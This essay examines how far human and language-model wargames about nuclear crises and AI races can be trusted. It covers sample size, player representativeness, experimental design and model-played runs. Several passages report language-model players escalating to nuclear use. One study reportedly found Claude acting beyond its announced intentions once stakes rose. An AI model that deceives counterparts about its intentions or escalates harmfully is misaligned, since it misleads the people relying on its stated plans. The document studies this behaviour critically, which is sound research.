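Nobody has published the outcome of each run of Intelligence Rising, so its correlation is unknown. The nuclear crisis wargame gives a rough idea of how much audiences alone can contribute, because its organisers ran it 12 times at 11 locations. In the first scenario, none of the seven groups at Tufts University went on nuclear alert, compared with seven of 12 groups in Argentina. But most of the variation between sites could be chance. A standard estimate of the correlation, based on the counts at all the sites, is about 0.02 in the first scenario and 0.06 in the second. The correlation could well be higher in Intelligence Rising because its facilitators, unlike those in the nuclear wargame, decide what the players' plans achieve.

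The formula also shows why more sessions with the same three facilitators would have limited value. At a correlation of 0.1, three facilitators could never provide more information than 30 independent runs, even if they ran the game thousands of times. Ten facilitators could provide as much information as about 32 independent runs by running the game only 43 times in total. The Intelligence Rising team has been adding facilitators since 2023, which should help, though existing facilitators recruit the new ones through their own professional networks.

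Even this calculation is somewhat optimistic. It treats the three clusters as independent, although the facilitators compared notes and drew players from overlapping groups. It also accounts only for random differences. If all three facilitators are too willing to let cyberattacks succeed, attacks will succeed too often in every cluster, and the design effect won't correct for that.

### Would experts and leaders choose differently?

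An unrepresentative pool of players is a smaller problem if leaders, specialists and ordinary people make similar choices. In *A (Very) Brief Introduction to (War)Gaming*, Reddie names biased samples as a known weakness of traditional wargames and lists the difference between elite and non-elite play as an open question. SIGNAL could help answer it, because its designers recruited national security and military personnel and university students, and for the online version added workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Every player also fills in a survey that covers expertise, but Letchford and colleagues left the analysis of expertise to future work.

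Letchford and colleagues do report one difference between the online and board versions. The three countries won about equally often in 461 online games, but in 26 games on a physical board, the country without nuclear weapons won considerably more often than the others. The board games had a narrower range of players and took place face to face. They could not tell whether people had played differently or the smaller sample was misleading.

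Most of the evidence on leaders comes from survey experiments, in which researchers give people slightly different versions of a situation and measure how the change affects their answers. In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer combined studies that had run the same experiment on both the public and elites such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) summarise and re-examine the results in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*. In 143 of the 162 comparisons, elites and the public did not differ significantly in how they responded, after a correction for the large number of tests. This seems encouraging for games that recruit students.

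But any two groups will look alike if a change in the scenario affects neither of them. Guntermann and Lenz found only 30 cases in which the change clearly affected the elites, and in 19 of those, elites and the public responded differently. They consider 30 cases too few for strong conclusions. Selecting cases this way also favours those in which a small elite sample happened to show a large effect, so 19 out of 30 probably exaggerates the gap between the groups. The evidence is therefore much less reassuring than the original 143 out of 162, but it doesn't show that leaders usually respond differently.

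Kertzer's study also compared what elites and the public think about foreign policy. The correlation between their views ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 in different years, and rose to between 0.76 and 0.90 after an adjustment for demographic characteristics such as age and education. Much of the gap between elites and the public therefore came from those characteristics. This suggests that recruiting a wider range of people for an AI strategy game might matter as much as recruiting people with impressive job titles.

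Many patterns in AI strategy games involve players who bend or break rules to gain an advantage. In five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, Bram found that all three groups were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. The tendency was strongest among committed ideologues, politicians in highly competitive districts and people who saw their opponents as especially threatening. Keeping an opposing party out of office is quite different from breaking an arms agreement, but if the same is true in an AI race, students might be a reasonable stand-in for officials in games that tempt players to cheat, provided the rivalry feels as threatening to the students as it would to officials.

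The nuclear crisis wargame allows a more direct comparison, because some of its groups included a nuclear expert. In the second scenario, 39 of the 48 groups with an expert went on nuclear alert, as did 40 of the 49 without one. Six of the groups with an expert used nuclear weapons, compared with three of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap was larger for plans to disable the enemy's control over its nuclear weapons with a cyberattack, which 28 of the groups with an expert made (58%), compared with 39 of the others (80%). Experts may have been warier of the attack, but one gap of this size can appear by chance when researchers compare several outcomes. A single expert in a group of four to six people may also have had limited influence.

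All-expert groups can play quite consistently from one game to the next. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations describes an analysis of strategic wargames at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016, each with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. The adversary, the intensity of the crisis and the players all changed between games, but players used cyber operations in much the same way. A few individuals are therefore unlikely to have produced the pattern. However, the games shared a host institution, and they don't show whether people outside the US government would have played the same way.

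Schunn, McGregor and Saner asked novices, people with intermediate experience and experts to write in their own words what they would do in platoon leadership scenarios. All three groups used the same strategies, and about the same number of them, but they differed in how often they chose each one. A separate group of experts rated the answers and found differences in how well people carried out the same strategy.

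If AI strategy games are similar, students could discover most of the moves that officials would consider, such as a secret project or a joint safety programme, but choose them more or less often than officials would. Suppose that 40% of student teams and 10% of teams of experienced diplomats would break a treaty (invented numbers). Games with students would show that treaties can fail through cheating, but would overstate how often this happens by a factor of four. An experiment could still find that better monitoring halves cheating in both groups, to 20% and 5%. Evidence that leaders and students respond similarly to a change therefore doesn't justify using the students' frequencies for leaders.

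## What do controlled, repeated wargames add?

An experimental wargame measures how much one change to a game alters what players do. Every group starts from the same position and plays by the same rules, except for one feature that the researchers vary. The researchers randomly assign each group to a version and choose the outcome they will compare before play begins. The result is the difference between the versions, so how often the outcome occurs in either version matters much less.

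Random assignment distinguishes an experiment from simply trying two variants, as the AI Futures Project did with its cautious American and Chinese governments. If a coin toss assigns enough groups to each version, both versions will have similar proportions of strict facilitators and players who fear AI.

Letchford and colleagues also want experiments to be neutral, meaning that players have reasonable options that, if chosen, would count against the researchers' hypothesis. SIGNAL, their game for studying nuclear escalation, therefore includes a rough conventional equivalent for each nuclear weapon, so players don't have to use nuclear weapons to achieve their goals.

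### Biases that cancel and biases that don't

Suppose real leaders would break a treaty 30% of the time without inspections and 10% of the time with them. Players in a game cheat more freely because nobody gets hurt, which adds 20 percentage points to both figures. The game then produces rates of 50% and 30%, which are far too high, but the 20-point difference between them still matches the real effect of inspections.

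Other biases multiply a rate instead of adding to it. If students cheat four times as often as diplomats and inspections halve cheating in both groups, the students' rate might fall from 40% to 20% while the diplomats' falls from 10% to 5%. The ratio carries over, but the difference in points doesn't. A researcher who saw only the students' results wouldn't know whether to expect inspections to halve the diplomats' rate or cut it by 20 points.

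Comparing versions of a game doesn't cancel out a bias that depends on the feature that varies between them. Students who have read a lot about arms control might trust inspectors more than a head of state would. A facilitator who expects inspections to work might describe the inspectors as highly competent, which would improve the results in only the version with inspections.

It is also hard to tell whether an intervention affects an outcome that almost never happens, such as a last-minute delay of RTAI for safety reasons. If researchers gave half of the groups a frightening safety report and still saw no delays, the report might have had no effect, or it might have made many teams hesitate without changing their decision.

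Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Wargames to Address the Complexity—Scarcity Gap*, say they aim to identify a change in behaviour, not to predict behaviour. They note that players don't have to act as they would in the real world for an experiment to show that the varied feature caused a difference within the game. But players do have to respond to that feature in a similar way to leaders for the result to be evidence about leaders.

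### SIGNAL and smaller nuclear weapons

SIGNAL's designers wanted to know whether "tailored" nuclear weapons, which have a low explosive yield or specialised effects, make nuclear use more likely. Supporters argue that these weapons deter attacks by making threats to retaliate more believable. Critics argue that leaders would be more willing to use them, and that a country under attack can't tell whether an incoming missile carries a small warhead or a large one.

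In the online game, three players lead the fictional countries Green, Purple and Orange for five rounds. Each round, they first place tokens on the map and cards face down, which shows the others where they might act and whether they might use nuclear weapons. They can bluff, negotiate and form alliances before carrying out their moves. They score points for infrastructure, resources and keeping their home territory.

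Green and Purple always have large nuclear weapons, each of which permanently destroys six spaces on the map. In the treatment games, they also have a low-yield weapon that destroys one space and an electromagnetic weapon that temporarily disables infrastructure. Orange never has nuclear weapons.

Reddie and Goldblum (2023) analysed 425 games with 1,275 players in *Evidence of the unthinkable*. Their regression results imply that players used nuclear weapons in 152 of the 209 control games (72.7%) and 158 of the 216 games with tailored weapons (73.1%). The rate was 0.4 percentage points higher with tailored weapons, with a 95% interval from about 8 points lower to 9 points higher. Tailored weapons therefore had no detectable effect, though a modest one in either direction remains possible.

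Players knew which round was the last and that nobody could retaliate after it. Reddie and Goldblum therefore repeated the analysis without each game's final round. Nuclear use fell to about 61% of the control games and 66% of the treatment games, because in roughly 40 games players had used nuclear weapons only in the final round. The 5-point gap between the two groups could still easily be due to chance. Organisers of AI strategy games could run the same check on their own records, since many of the cyberattacks and broken treaties they report also come shortly before the session ends.

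The same researchers gave 208 people a survey with a similar choice of weapons and got a very different result. Respondents advised the leader of a fictional country through a dispute over a military base, a cyberattack and a nuclear threat. About 33% of those with only large nuclear weapons recommended nuclear use at some point, compared with 64% of those who also had tailored ones.

Part of this gap may come from the survey's design. Respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked, and those with tailored weapons had more nuclear options to choose from. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only each person's top recommendation, the figures were about 9% and 15%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the game could also have hidden a real effect, because so many players were already using nuclear weapons to win points. There is no real nuclear crisis with tailored weapons to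 compare against, so it is unclear which method is closer to the truth.

Some players weren't trying to win. Letchford and colleagues saw people provoke others for fun, use nuclear weapons at random or try to arrange a peaceful three-way tie, which the scoring made impossible. Such players appear in both versions, so they don't favour either one, but they make the difference between the versions look smaller. If they decided a fifth of the games, a 20-point difference in the other games would shrink to 16 points overall.

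Even an online game can have trouble getting enough players together at the same time. *Experiences with SIGNAL* (Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju, 2021) reports that thousands of people played, but often fewer than three were online at once. Players complained about waiting, and team members took turns on "play duty", logging in whenever somebody needed opponents. Most of the recorded games came from paid participants.

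Reddie and Goldblum also excluded games that somebody left early, which is sensible but can undo some of the benefit of random assignment. If players quit more often after losing six spaces to a large bomb than after losing one to a small bomb, comparing the remaining games is no longer fair. The two groups have similar numbers of games, which is mildly reassuring.

### Cyber weapons and nuclear restraint

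*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used the International Crisis Wargame to study cyberattacks on the systems through which a government controls its nuclear weapons. In this game, 580 people played through a nuclear crisis in 115 small groups. Many scholars expect a country with vulnerable systems to strike early, before it loses the ability to strike.

The researchers varied whether each group had a cyber weapon that could probably cut off the enemy's control of its own nuclear forces, and whether the group learned that the enemy had such a weapon against it. They randomly assigned each group to one of the four resulting conditions.

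In the milder scenario, a neighbouring country seizes a disputed region. In the more violent one, it invades and prepares its nuclear forces. Each group wrote a plan and chose from a list of 16 actions. There was no opposing team or adjudication, and the invasion went ahead whatever a group had done about the disputed region. Every group therefore faced the same situation, which would be impossible with live rivals.

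| Condition | Nuclear alert, milder scenario | Nuclear use, invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and own systems vulnerable | 38% | 11% |
| Own systems vulnerable only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No group used nuclear weapons in the milder scenario. In the invasion scenario, nine groups did, and all nine had the cyber weapon. If about half of the 97 groups in that scenario had the cyber weapon, all nine would have it by chance less than 1% of the time. The nuclear alert results are much weaker evidence. In the milder scenario, groups with the cyber weapon were about 12 percentage points more likely to go on alert, but the margin of error is about 17 points.

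The groups' plans and a survey of the players help explain the result. In the milder scenario, 60% of players whose own systems were vulnerable and who had no cyber weapon said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would work if launched. Having the cyber weapon seems to have made groups bolder. After the invasion, 43 plans discussed destroying or disabling the enemy's nuclear forces, and 39 of those relied on a cyberattack, often combined with conventional strikes.

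The written plans also showed a danger that would not have appeared in a count of nuclear strikes. Some groups with vulnerable systems authorized lower-level commanders to launch, or automated the decision. This makes it harder for an enemy to disable the weapons but easier to launch them by accident.

The comparison is less clean than it appears in the table, because just over 30% of the groups without the cyber weapon wrote one into their invasion plans anyway. This usually makes the measured effect smaller than the true one, as when patients in the control group of a drug trial get hold of the drug. An AI strategy game with free-text actions would have the same problem if teams in the version without inspections invented their own inspectors.

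Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyber weapon more powerful than any that is likely to exist. If it had made no difference, they could have concluded that weaker ones wouldn't either. Since it did, the result shows what players do with a near-perfect weapon, and a realistic one could have a much smaller effect.

Players used nuclear weapons in 73% of SIGNAL games, but 9% of groups in the International Crisis Wargame used them after the invasion. Much of this gap probably comes from the games' design. SIGNAL's creators avoided building in any taboo against nuclear use, and a nuclear strike cost players about as much as other military actions. In the International Crisis Wargame, the groups acted as cabinets responsible for a country whose civilians were dying, and many wrote that they wanted to avoid nuclear war. Averaging the two rates would be pointless, but each experiment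 can still provide evidence about the feature it varied.

### The argument over who plays

In *Next-generation wargames* (*Science*, 2018), Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues argued for large experimental games. They said cheap game-development software and cloud computing would let researchers collect thousands of people's decisions and analyse them statistically. Lakkaraju and colleagues explain that such games matter for studying nuclear crises because these are too complicated to model from first principles and too rare to study through historical data.

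Jenny Oberholtzer and colleagues replied in *Science* in 2019 that statistically significant results are likely to be irrelevant to policy if the players are unlike real decision-makers. Running more games with the same kinds of player doesn't solve this problem.

Lakkaraju and colleagues, several of whom wrote the original proposal, call this "an empirical question that should be tested" rather than a limitation of the method. They cite studies in which experts and non-experts both show cognitive biases, though not necessarily the same ones. They add that games with non-experts can reveal strategies worth considering even if the two groups decide very differently.

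SIGNAL has since provided a partial test. Reddie and Goldblum found only negligible differences in nuclear use between games with more and fewer players who had a degree, knowledge of nuclear issues or a job in national security. But the estimates are imprecise. The odds of nuclear use could have been anywhere from about a fifth lower to almost half higher for each additional player with a national security background. The test is also limited because few people with national security jobs have advised a president in a crisis.

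The comparison also doesn't fully answer the objection. An experiment depends on officials and other people responding similarly to the feature it varies, and similar overall rates of nuclear use don't show that they do. Tailored weapons could make officials more cautious and everyone else less so, and the effects would cancel out in the total. Oberholtzer and colleagues are right that sample size can't make players representative, but their conclusion that the results are probably irrelevant also needs evidence. Researchers could get some by randomly assigning both officials and members of the public to the same set of game versions.

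### Choosing between open play and an experiment

Lin-Greenberg and colleagues distinguish experimental games from observational ones, in which researchers study play without varying anything between groups. According to Tecott's review of their article, they think the research question should determine the design. A more immersive game may bring players' thinking closer to that of real decision-makers, but its extra detail makes it harder to isolate the effect of any one factor.

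For AI strategy games, this suggests using open play to discover what might happen and experiments to find out what causes it. Players of Intelligence Rising invented their own ways to evade treaties, so the designers didn't have to think of every one. Once secret research emerged as a common way to cheat, an experiment could test whether inspections reduce it.

Lin-Greenberg and colleagues think wargames are better at explaining outcomes than predicting them. Tecott thinks this undersells the method, because knowing what causes a behaviour should help people predict it, and repeated experiments should at least change researchers' views about how one factor probably affects another. If inspections reduce cheating in a good experiment, researchers can reasonably expect them to help in reality too, but the experiment doesn't show how often real treaties will fail.

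### An experiment on an AI race

A controlled version of Intelligence Rising could test how players respond to verification, whose value the current rules partly assume.

All runs would begin just after the four teams have signed a treaty that bans research towards RTAI for two turns, because few ordinary runs produce such a treaty. If the teams had to negotiate one, inspections might also affect which groups signed. The researchers would then be comparing different kinds of group, even though they had assigned the versions at random.

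In half of the runs, inspectors have a 50% chance each turn, decided by dice, of exposing any banned project. The other half have no inspectors. The treaty counts as broken if any team puts research capacity into a banned project during the two turns, even if nobody finds out. Counting only exposed violations could make inspections seem to increase cheating when they actually reduce it. Suppose inspections cut the share of broken treaties from 50% to 20%. Inspectors would expose at least half of the remaining violations, while those in the runs without inspectors might all go undiscovered.

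Each facilitator would run both versions equally often, and a computer would choose the version only after the players arrived. A facilitator who is lenient with cheating would therefore affect both versions. The facilitator could ask teams privately whether they intend to comply, but would have to do so in every run or in none. The digital game sheets would record the teams' research allocations directly, so nobody would have to judge afterwards whether a team had broken a treaty.

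The researchers would also need to decide how many runs to hold. The power of an experiment is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. For two equal groups, a standard formula for 80% power with a 5% significance test is:

runs per version = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of treaties that teams keep in the two versions, and p̄ is their average. If inspections raise the share from 50% to 80%, the formula gives 39 runs per version. Whetzel and colleagues point out that smaller effects need larger samples, and the number of runs needed grows quickly.

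| Treaties kept without inspections | Treaties kept with inspections | Runs per version | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 20 | 40 |
| 50% | 80% | 39 | 78 |
| 50% | 70% | 93 | 186 |
| 50% | 60% | 388 | 776 |

Seventy-eight runs is nearly twice the 43 that Intelligence Rising's facilitators completed in about four years. At that pace, the experiment would take seven years, and it would need between 600 and 900 players. With only 43 runs, it would have only slightly more than an even chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 80%, even though that is a very large effect.

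Researchers could run fewer sessions by adapting the design of the International Crisis Wargame. Its groups had no live opponents, so about ten could play in an average session. In an AI version, researchers could ask each group to play Alphabet's leadership, give it ambiguous intelligence about Tencent's compliance and have it decide whether to continue research in secret. They could then get 78 decisions from about eight sessions. They would lose the negotiations and the rivals' reactions, so this design would be better for studying the temptation to cheat than for studying how a race unfolds.

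Neither design could show whether inspections would work in practice, because the 50% chance of exposure is an assumption. Real inspectors might find it much harder to detect a secret training run. Testing several detection rates could show how much this matters, though each additional rate would need its own runs.

Intelligence Rising, RAND's Day After series and the AI Futures Project's exercise have all varied their games without reporting a randomised comparison. The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, recommends experimental games in *Play to prevent* for a related subject, the use of AI in nuclear decisions. *Wargaming as a Methodology* (Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer, 2021) treats games as more or less experimental. Existing series could become more experimental with a small change. The facilitators of a teaching game, for example, could toss a coin before each session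 to decide a single rule. The sessions would happen anyway, so the comparison would require almost nothing extra, although it would take years to produce a clear answer.

Testing the objection that the players are unrepresentative would take far more runs. Suppose inspections improve compliance by 30 points among students and not at all among officials. Detecting that difference between the two groups would take roughly four times as many runs as detecting the 30-point effect, or more than 300, with officials playing in half of them. Few organisers could recruit that many officials, which is one reason for the interest in using language models as players.

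## Can games played by language models supply more runs?

Software can play hundreds of runs in a few hours, with no players to recruit. An organiser can either write code that chooses every team's moves or have language models play the roles. Both methods can produce enough runs to make chance a minor problem. With 1,000 runs, the 95% margin of error for an outcome that occurs in half of them is about 3 percentage points, compared with 15 points for 43 runs. The resulting estimate describes how the game goes when that particular code or those models choose the moves.

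### Runs played by code

*Sinews of War* is a board game about military supply, in which an attack can fail because fuel and ammunition never arrive. Its designer, a retired US Army officer named Chretien, turned it into a computer program and simulated 1,000 campaigns (*What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment Wargame 1,000 Times?*, 2026). Chretien used generative AI to help write the program, but the program itself chose the moves for both sides.

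Chretien looked for implausible results, traced each one to an assumption or a rule, and ran the campaigns again. The first version, for example, measured supply lines as straight lines, even where mountains would block convoys. The aim was to test the game's design rather than predict a war, and Chretien found these corrections more valuable than the final tables of wins.

A win rate from such campaigns depends on both the rules and the code that picks the moves. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026), a test of cheap AI players on a new strategy game, first had simple programs play each other. Under the same rules, a program that looks ahead won 97% of its games against one that picks legal moves at random, but only 30% against one that follows fixed instructions.

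Random moves would be a useful baseline for an AI strategy game, because they don't depend on opinions about China, treaties or AI safety. If governments fell behind companies as often under random play as they do when people play, the rules alone would be enough to produce the pattern.

Random play works only where a program can choose from a list of options. An organiser could simulate the research allocations, elections and safety rolls of Intelligence Rising this way, but not a treaty that players write in their own words.

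### Runs played by language models

Language models can handle free text. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) made an early case for using them to automate games in which players can attempt anything. Automating such games had been intractable because earlier software couldn't reason from one text to another without training for the task. The organiser writes instructions, called a prompt, that tell the model which role it is playing and what has happened so far, and the model replies with a move.

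How often an in-game event occurs in these runs depends on the rules, the model and the prompts together. Changing the model can change the result considerably. In *Legal Is Not Good*, four small language models all did worse than random play, even though they could choose only legal moves. In *TextCraft* (2026), a strategy game that models play entirely through text, GPT-6 Astra won 96 of its 100 tournament games. The *TextCraft* models scored almost equally well when quizzed on recorded positions, so the differences in play came from how they used the information, not from whether they could read it.

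More runs won't remove a model's bias. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, compare this to weighing the same steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise wrong answer. The design effect, used earlier for runs that share a facilitator, also applies to runs that share a model. If the correlation between such runs is 0.1, 1,000 runs by one model contain about as much information about models in general as ten runs by ten different models, and neither set is direct evidence about people.

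### Do models play like people?

In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues directly compared 214 national security experts with several language models that are now obsolete. In their fictional crisis, tension is rising between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait, and American forces have a new autonomous weapon. Teams first decide how to use it, for example whether to fire only if fired upon. They then learn that the president ordered fully automatic fire and that a misfire caused Chinese casualties, and they recommend a response. The researchers varied details such as the weapon's accuracy, the crew's training and China's reaction.

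The models and the experts broadly agreed on overall strategy but differed significantly on individual actions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) describes the models' responses as sometimes more aggressive than the experts' and sensitive to changes in the scenario. When a model had to write out a team's discussion before deciding, the simulated experts agreed with each other far too readily. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices.

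Given that last result, an organiser who wants a varied group of simulated players could write 200 biographies of diplomats, engineers and generals and still get players who behave much alike. Newer models may follow such descriptions better, but the organiser should check this before treating the runs as a sample of different people.

Concern about aggression also predates language models. When the US military first tried replacing human players with computer models, play became more "rational", but nuclear use increased.

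Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever replace the players in an open-ended professional game. Human players have grudges and friendships, care about survival, and forget things. A model can draw on far more information than any official, which makes it less realistic. Some of this seems fixable, since an organiser can withhold documents or write a grudge into the prompt. But nobody knows much about what officials forget in a crisis, so it would be hard to tell whether the simulated forgetting was realistic.

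*Mind or Message?* (2026) tested models as simulated negotiators in talks over several issues, where the experimenters knew each side's hidden priorities. The models could write fluent messages while failing to work out what their partners wanted, and a reader couldn't detect this from the transcript alone. Two models playing Washington and Beijing might therefore fail to agree on a treaty because one misread the other, even if terms acceptable to both existed.

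In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) make the more basic objection that treating games played only by models as wargames is a "category error", because wargames are a method for studying human judgement. In their view, such games provide data about language models but very little about how people would handle a nuclear crisis.

League and Dawson agree about the human crisis but argue that people may make future decisions with AI advisers, in which case researchers also need to know how the models behave. An AI strategy game may include an AI as a character. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, a person plays that role, but a language model is arguably a more natural choice for it than for the role of president. Today's models might still be a poor guide to the far more capable AI in the scenario.

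### Explaining nuclear escalation in model-run games

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put five models in charge of nations in simulated wargames. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to get into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, found much more frequent nuclear use. In its game, two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on Cold War states, face a crisis over matters such as territory or scarce resources. The players were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*. Each turn, both sides announce their intentions and then act, but their actions don't have to match their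 announcements. Payne's *Shall we play a game?* (2026) reports that the models could also remember earlier shocks and that they produced about 760,000 words of reasoning.

Panda and Reddie report that across 21 match-ups, tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of games and strategic nuclear threats in 76%. These percentages fit counts of 20 and 16 games. For 20 out of 21, the 95% interval is about 76% to more than 99%, so chance can't explain the high rate, but the interval applies only to these three models in this game.

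The models also used deception. King's College London's *Shall we play a game* reports that Claude did what it announced while the stakes were low, but went further than it had announced once the conflict escalated. It did this only in scenarios without a deadline. The game's timing therefore seems to have affected whether a model's word was reliable, so counts of broken promises in simulated races may depend on whether the game has a deadline.

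Researchers disagree about what causes the escalation. Panda and Reddie suspect the models' training text. Classic works on nuclear strategy examine threats and resolve at length, while much less has been written about backing down. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data.

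League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the way a game is set up affects whether its AI players escalate. They placed two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a crisis over a disputed border. The AI players set their own goals and wrote their own moves. They avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without the demonstrations. In the third version, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

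League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that so few runs can't settle the question. Suppose there were three runs each of the second and third versions, with nuclear use in every run of the third and none of the second. Even if the new goal had no effect, a split that complete, in either direction, would occur by chance one time in ten. Their game also differed from Payne's in two ways at once, because the players had no assigned goals in the first two versions and never had to choose from a menu of moves.

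They therefore propose an experiment with a few hundred runs of one scenario, using a single fixed version of one model. Half of the runs would assign the goals and half would leave them to the players. Within each half, some players would choose from a menu and others would write their own moves. The results might look like this, with invented shares of runs that end in nuclear use:

| | Moves from a menu | Moves in the players' own words |
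|---|---|---|
| Game assigns the goals | 90% | 85% |
| Players set their own goals | 20% | 15% |

Here the assigned goals add 70 percentage points and the menu adds only five. With 400 runs, each comparison would have a margin of error of at most 10 points. This result would favour League and Dawson's explanation, but it wouldn't rule out Panda and Reddie's, because an assigned goal might lead a model to draw on the coercive strategies in its training text. A human team with the same instructions might also escalate, so a few runs with people would help.

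*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that simulations with language models most often ended in stalemates, pauses and coercive bargaining, and that nuclear use usually remained limited. According to the article, nuclear use was most plausible when a threat was critical but not existential, and tabletop exercises and political-military analysis led to similar conclusions. This agreement is mildly encouraging, though the same author drew the conclusions from all three methods.

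### Cooperation on request

Models can also be very cooperative. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had copies of Gemini Pro play two economic games repeatedly. In one version, two agents bid for shares of a resource worth 2 in total. An agent that bids x against a rival's bid of y earns:

payoff = 2x / (x + y) − x

If each agent cares only about the current round, both end up bidding 0.5 and earning 0.5. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither can gain by changing its bid alone. If both bid 0.1 instead, each still gets half of the resource but earns 0.9.

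When the prompt told the agents to maximise their profit for the current round only, they settled at the Nash equilibrium. When another prompt told them to maximise their total over ten rounds, they moved to low bids and shared the gains. But that prompt also explained that everybody would benefit from lowering their bids together, and advised them to signal cooperation and punish exploitation. When agents got a long horizon without this advice, they changed their behaviour slowly, and the result depended on their random opening moves.

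Even with the advice, cooperation broke down when the agents knew only the group's combined bids. In Yao and colleagues' model of their reasoning, the agents also give less weight to other players' profits as the final round approaches. A simulated AI race with a known last turn could therefore produce late betrayals for much the same reason that players of SIGNAL used nuclear weapons in the final round.

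Payne's models almost always used nuclear weapons, and Yao and colleagues' models learned to share. The two studies used different games and mostly different models, so their results don't conflict. But an organiser who simulated a race for AI could probably produce either racing or restraint by choosing what to tell the players about their goals and the benefits of cooperating.

### A simulated AI race

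A 2026 proof of concept simulates the race between AI developers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek compete for computing power, capital and influence, and a model from each company plays that company. In each one-year turn, a company takes up to two of seven possible actions, such as buying computing power, lobbying its government or reducing a rival's influence. Panels of three models check the proposed moves, score the state of the world and adjust the values of the American and Chinese governments.

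The developers ran dozens of games, each lasting three turns. In some games, an event such as a breakthrough in AI alignment encouraged transparency, while partial nationalisation encouraged companies to accumulate resources. Companies could always message each other, and games in which they did had higher scores for global prosperity. DeepSeek's model kept becoming more transparent and democratic than its assigned values implied, and the developers don't know why.

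They describe these findings as preliminary and say that three turns are too few to show where a race would settle. The runs also can't add to the evidence on broken treaties or espionage, because companies are always truthful about their actions and the seven possible actions don't include signing an international agreement or stealing a model.

The scoring also has a large effect. The companies bought more computing power and invested more when the scoring gave more weight to resources, and they showed more restraint when it gave more weight to the panel's judgement of their alignment. Suppose companies raced in 80% of runs under one weighting and 30% under another (invented numbers). The developers could produce any figure in between by adjusting the weights, and nothing in the simulation would show which figure was right.

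The games played by language models reportedly resemble Intelligence Rising, including in their destabilising races and division into national blocs. But their rules tie each company's values to those of its home state and supply its computing power from a national pool, so the blocs are partly built in. The similarity therefore only weakly confirms the pattern found in human games.

A model might also be repeating a story from its training text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that when models in an open-ended simulation converge on a norm, researchers may be unable to tell whether it emerged from the interaction or came from the training text. League and Dawson saw a clear example in their Napoleonic wargames, where France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the state of the game world. A model whose training text includes *AI 2027* could likewise reproduce that scenario's cyberattacks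 and tight race in each of a thousand runs.

### When the same model writes the move and the result

In an open-ended game, someone has to decide what each action achieves. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, objects to using a language model to do this as well as to play, because the model's language then determines both what an actor tries to do and what happens as a result.

When one model both plays the teams and judges their actions, its biases can compound. Suppose that without bias, Tencent would try to steal Alphabet's research in 40% of runs and succeed in half of those attempts, so that 20% of runs would include a successful theft. A model that overrates cyberattacks might make Tencent attempt the theft in 60% of runs and let 75% of the attempts succeed. Successful thefts would then occur in 45% of runs, more than twice as often as they should. A human facilitator can also overrate cyberattacks,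 but doesn't usually play all four teams.

Matlin names five ways these games can fail. One is "decision laundering", which presumably means using a simulation to make an existing preference look like an independent finding. Another is "role collapse", where the model stops playing its character convincingly. The other three are adjudication that nobody can inspect, escalation caused by the adjudication, and a failure of strategic imagination. Matlin concludes that no such game should inform policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, meaning a documented argument that others can check. Until then, the proper use of these games is to stress-test AI systems that might influence decisions.

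Organisers can reduce the overlap between player and judge. Ordinary code could handle the technology tree, the scores and the dice in Intelligence Rising, leaving only the free-text policies for a judge. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), an American research laboratory, has worked on combining language models with AFSIM, an established military simulation. The models could then choose the moves while conventional software calculates the physical results. No equivalent software exists for calculating whether Congress would accept the nationalisation of Microsoft, so the overlap remains for much of an AI strategy game.

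### Testing the rules before people play

Automated runs are best used to supplement human players, not replace them. Organisers could use these runs to find which rules most affect a result, then devote their few human sessions to those rules.

Researchers who simulate social systems with language models already limit their claims in a similar way. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which simulates how AI benchmarks are used, treats the size of its effects as a product of the chosen settings, not as a prediction. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) has an archive of 3,615 simulated games about a dispute over Greenland, but it relies mainly on the direction of effects and the ranking of models, and treats exact effect sizes as descriptive.

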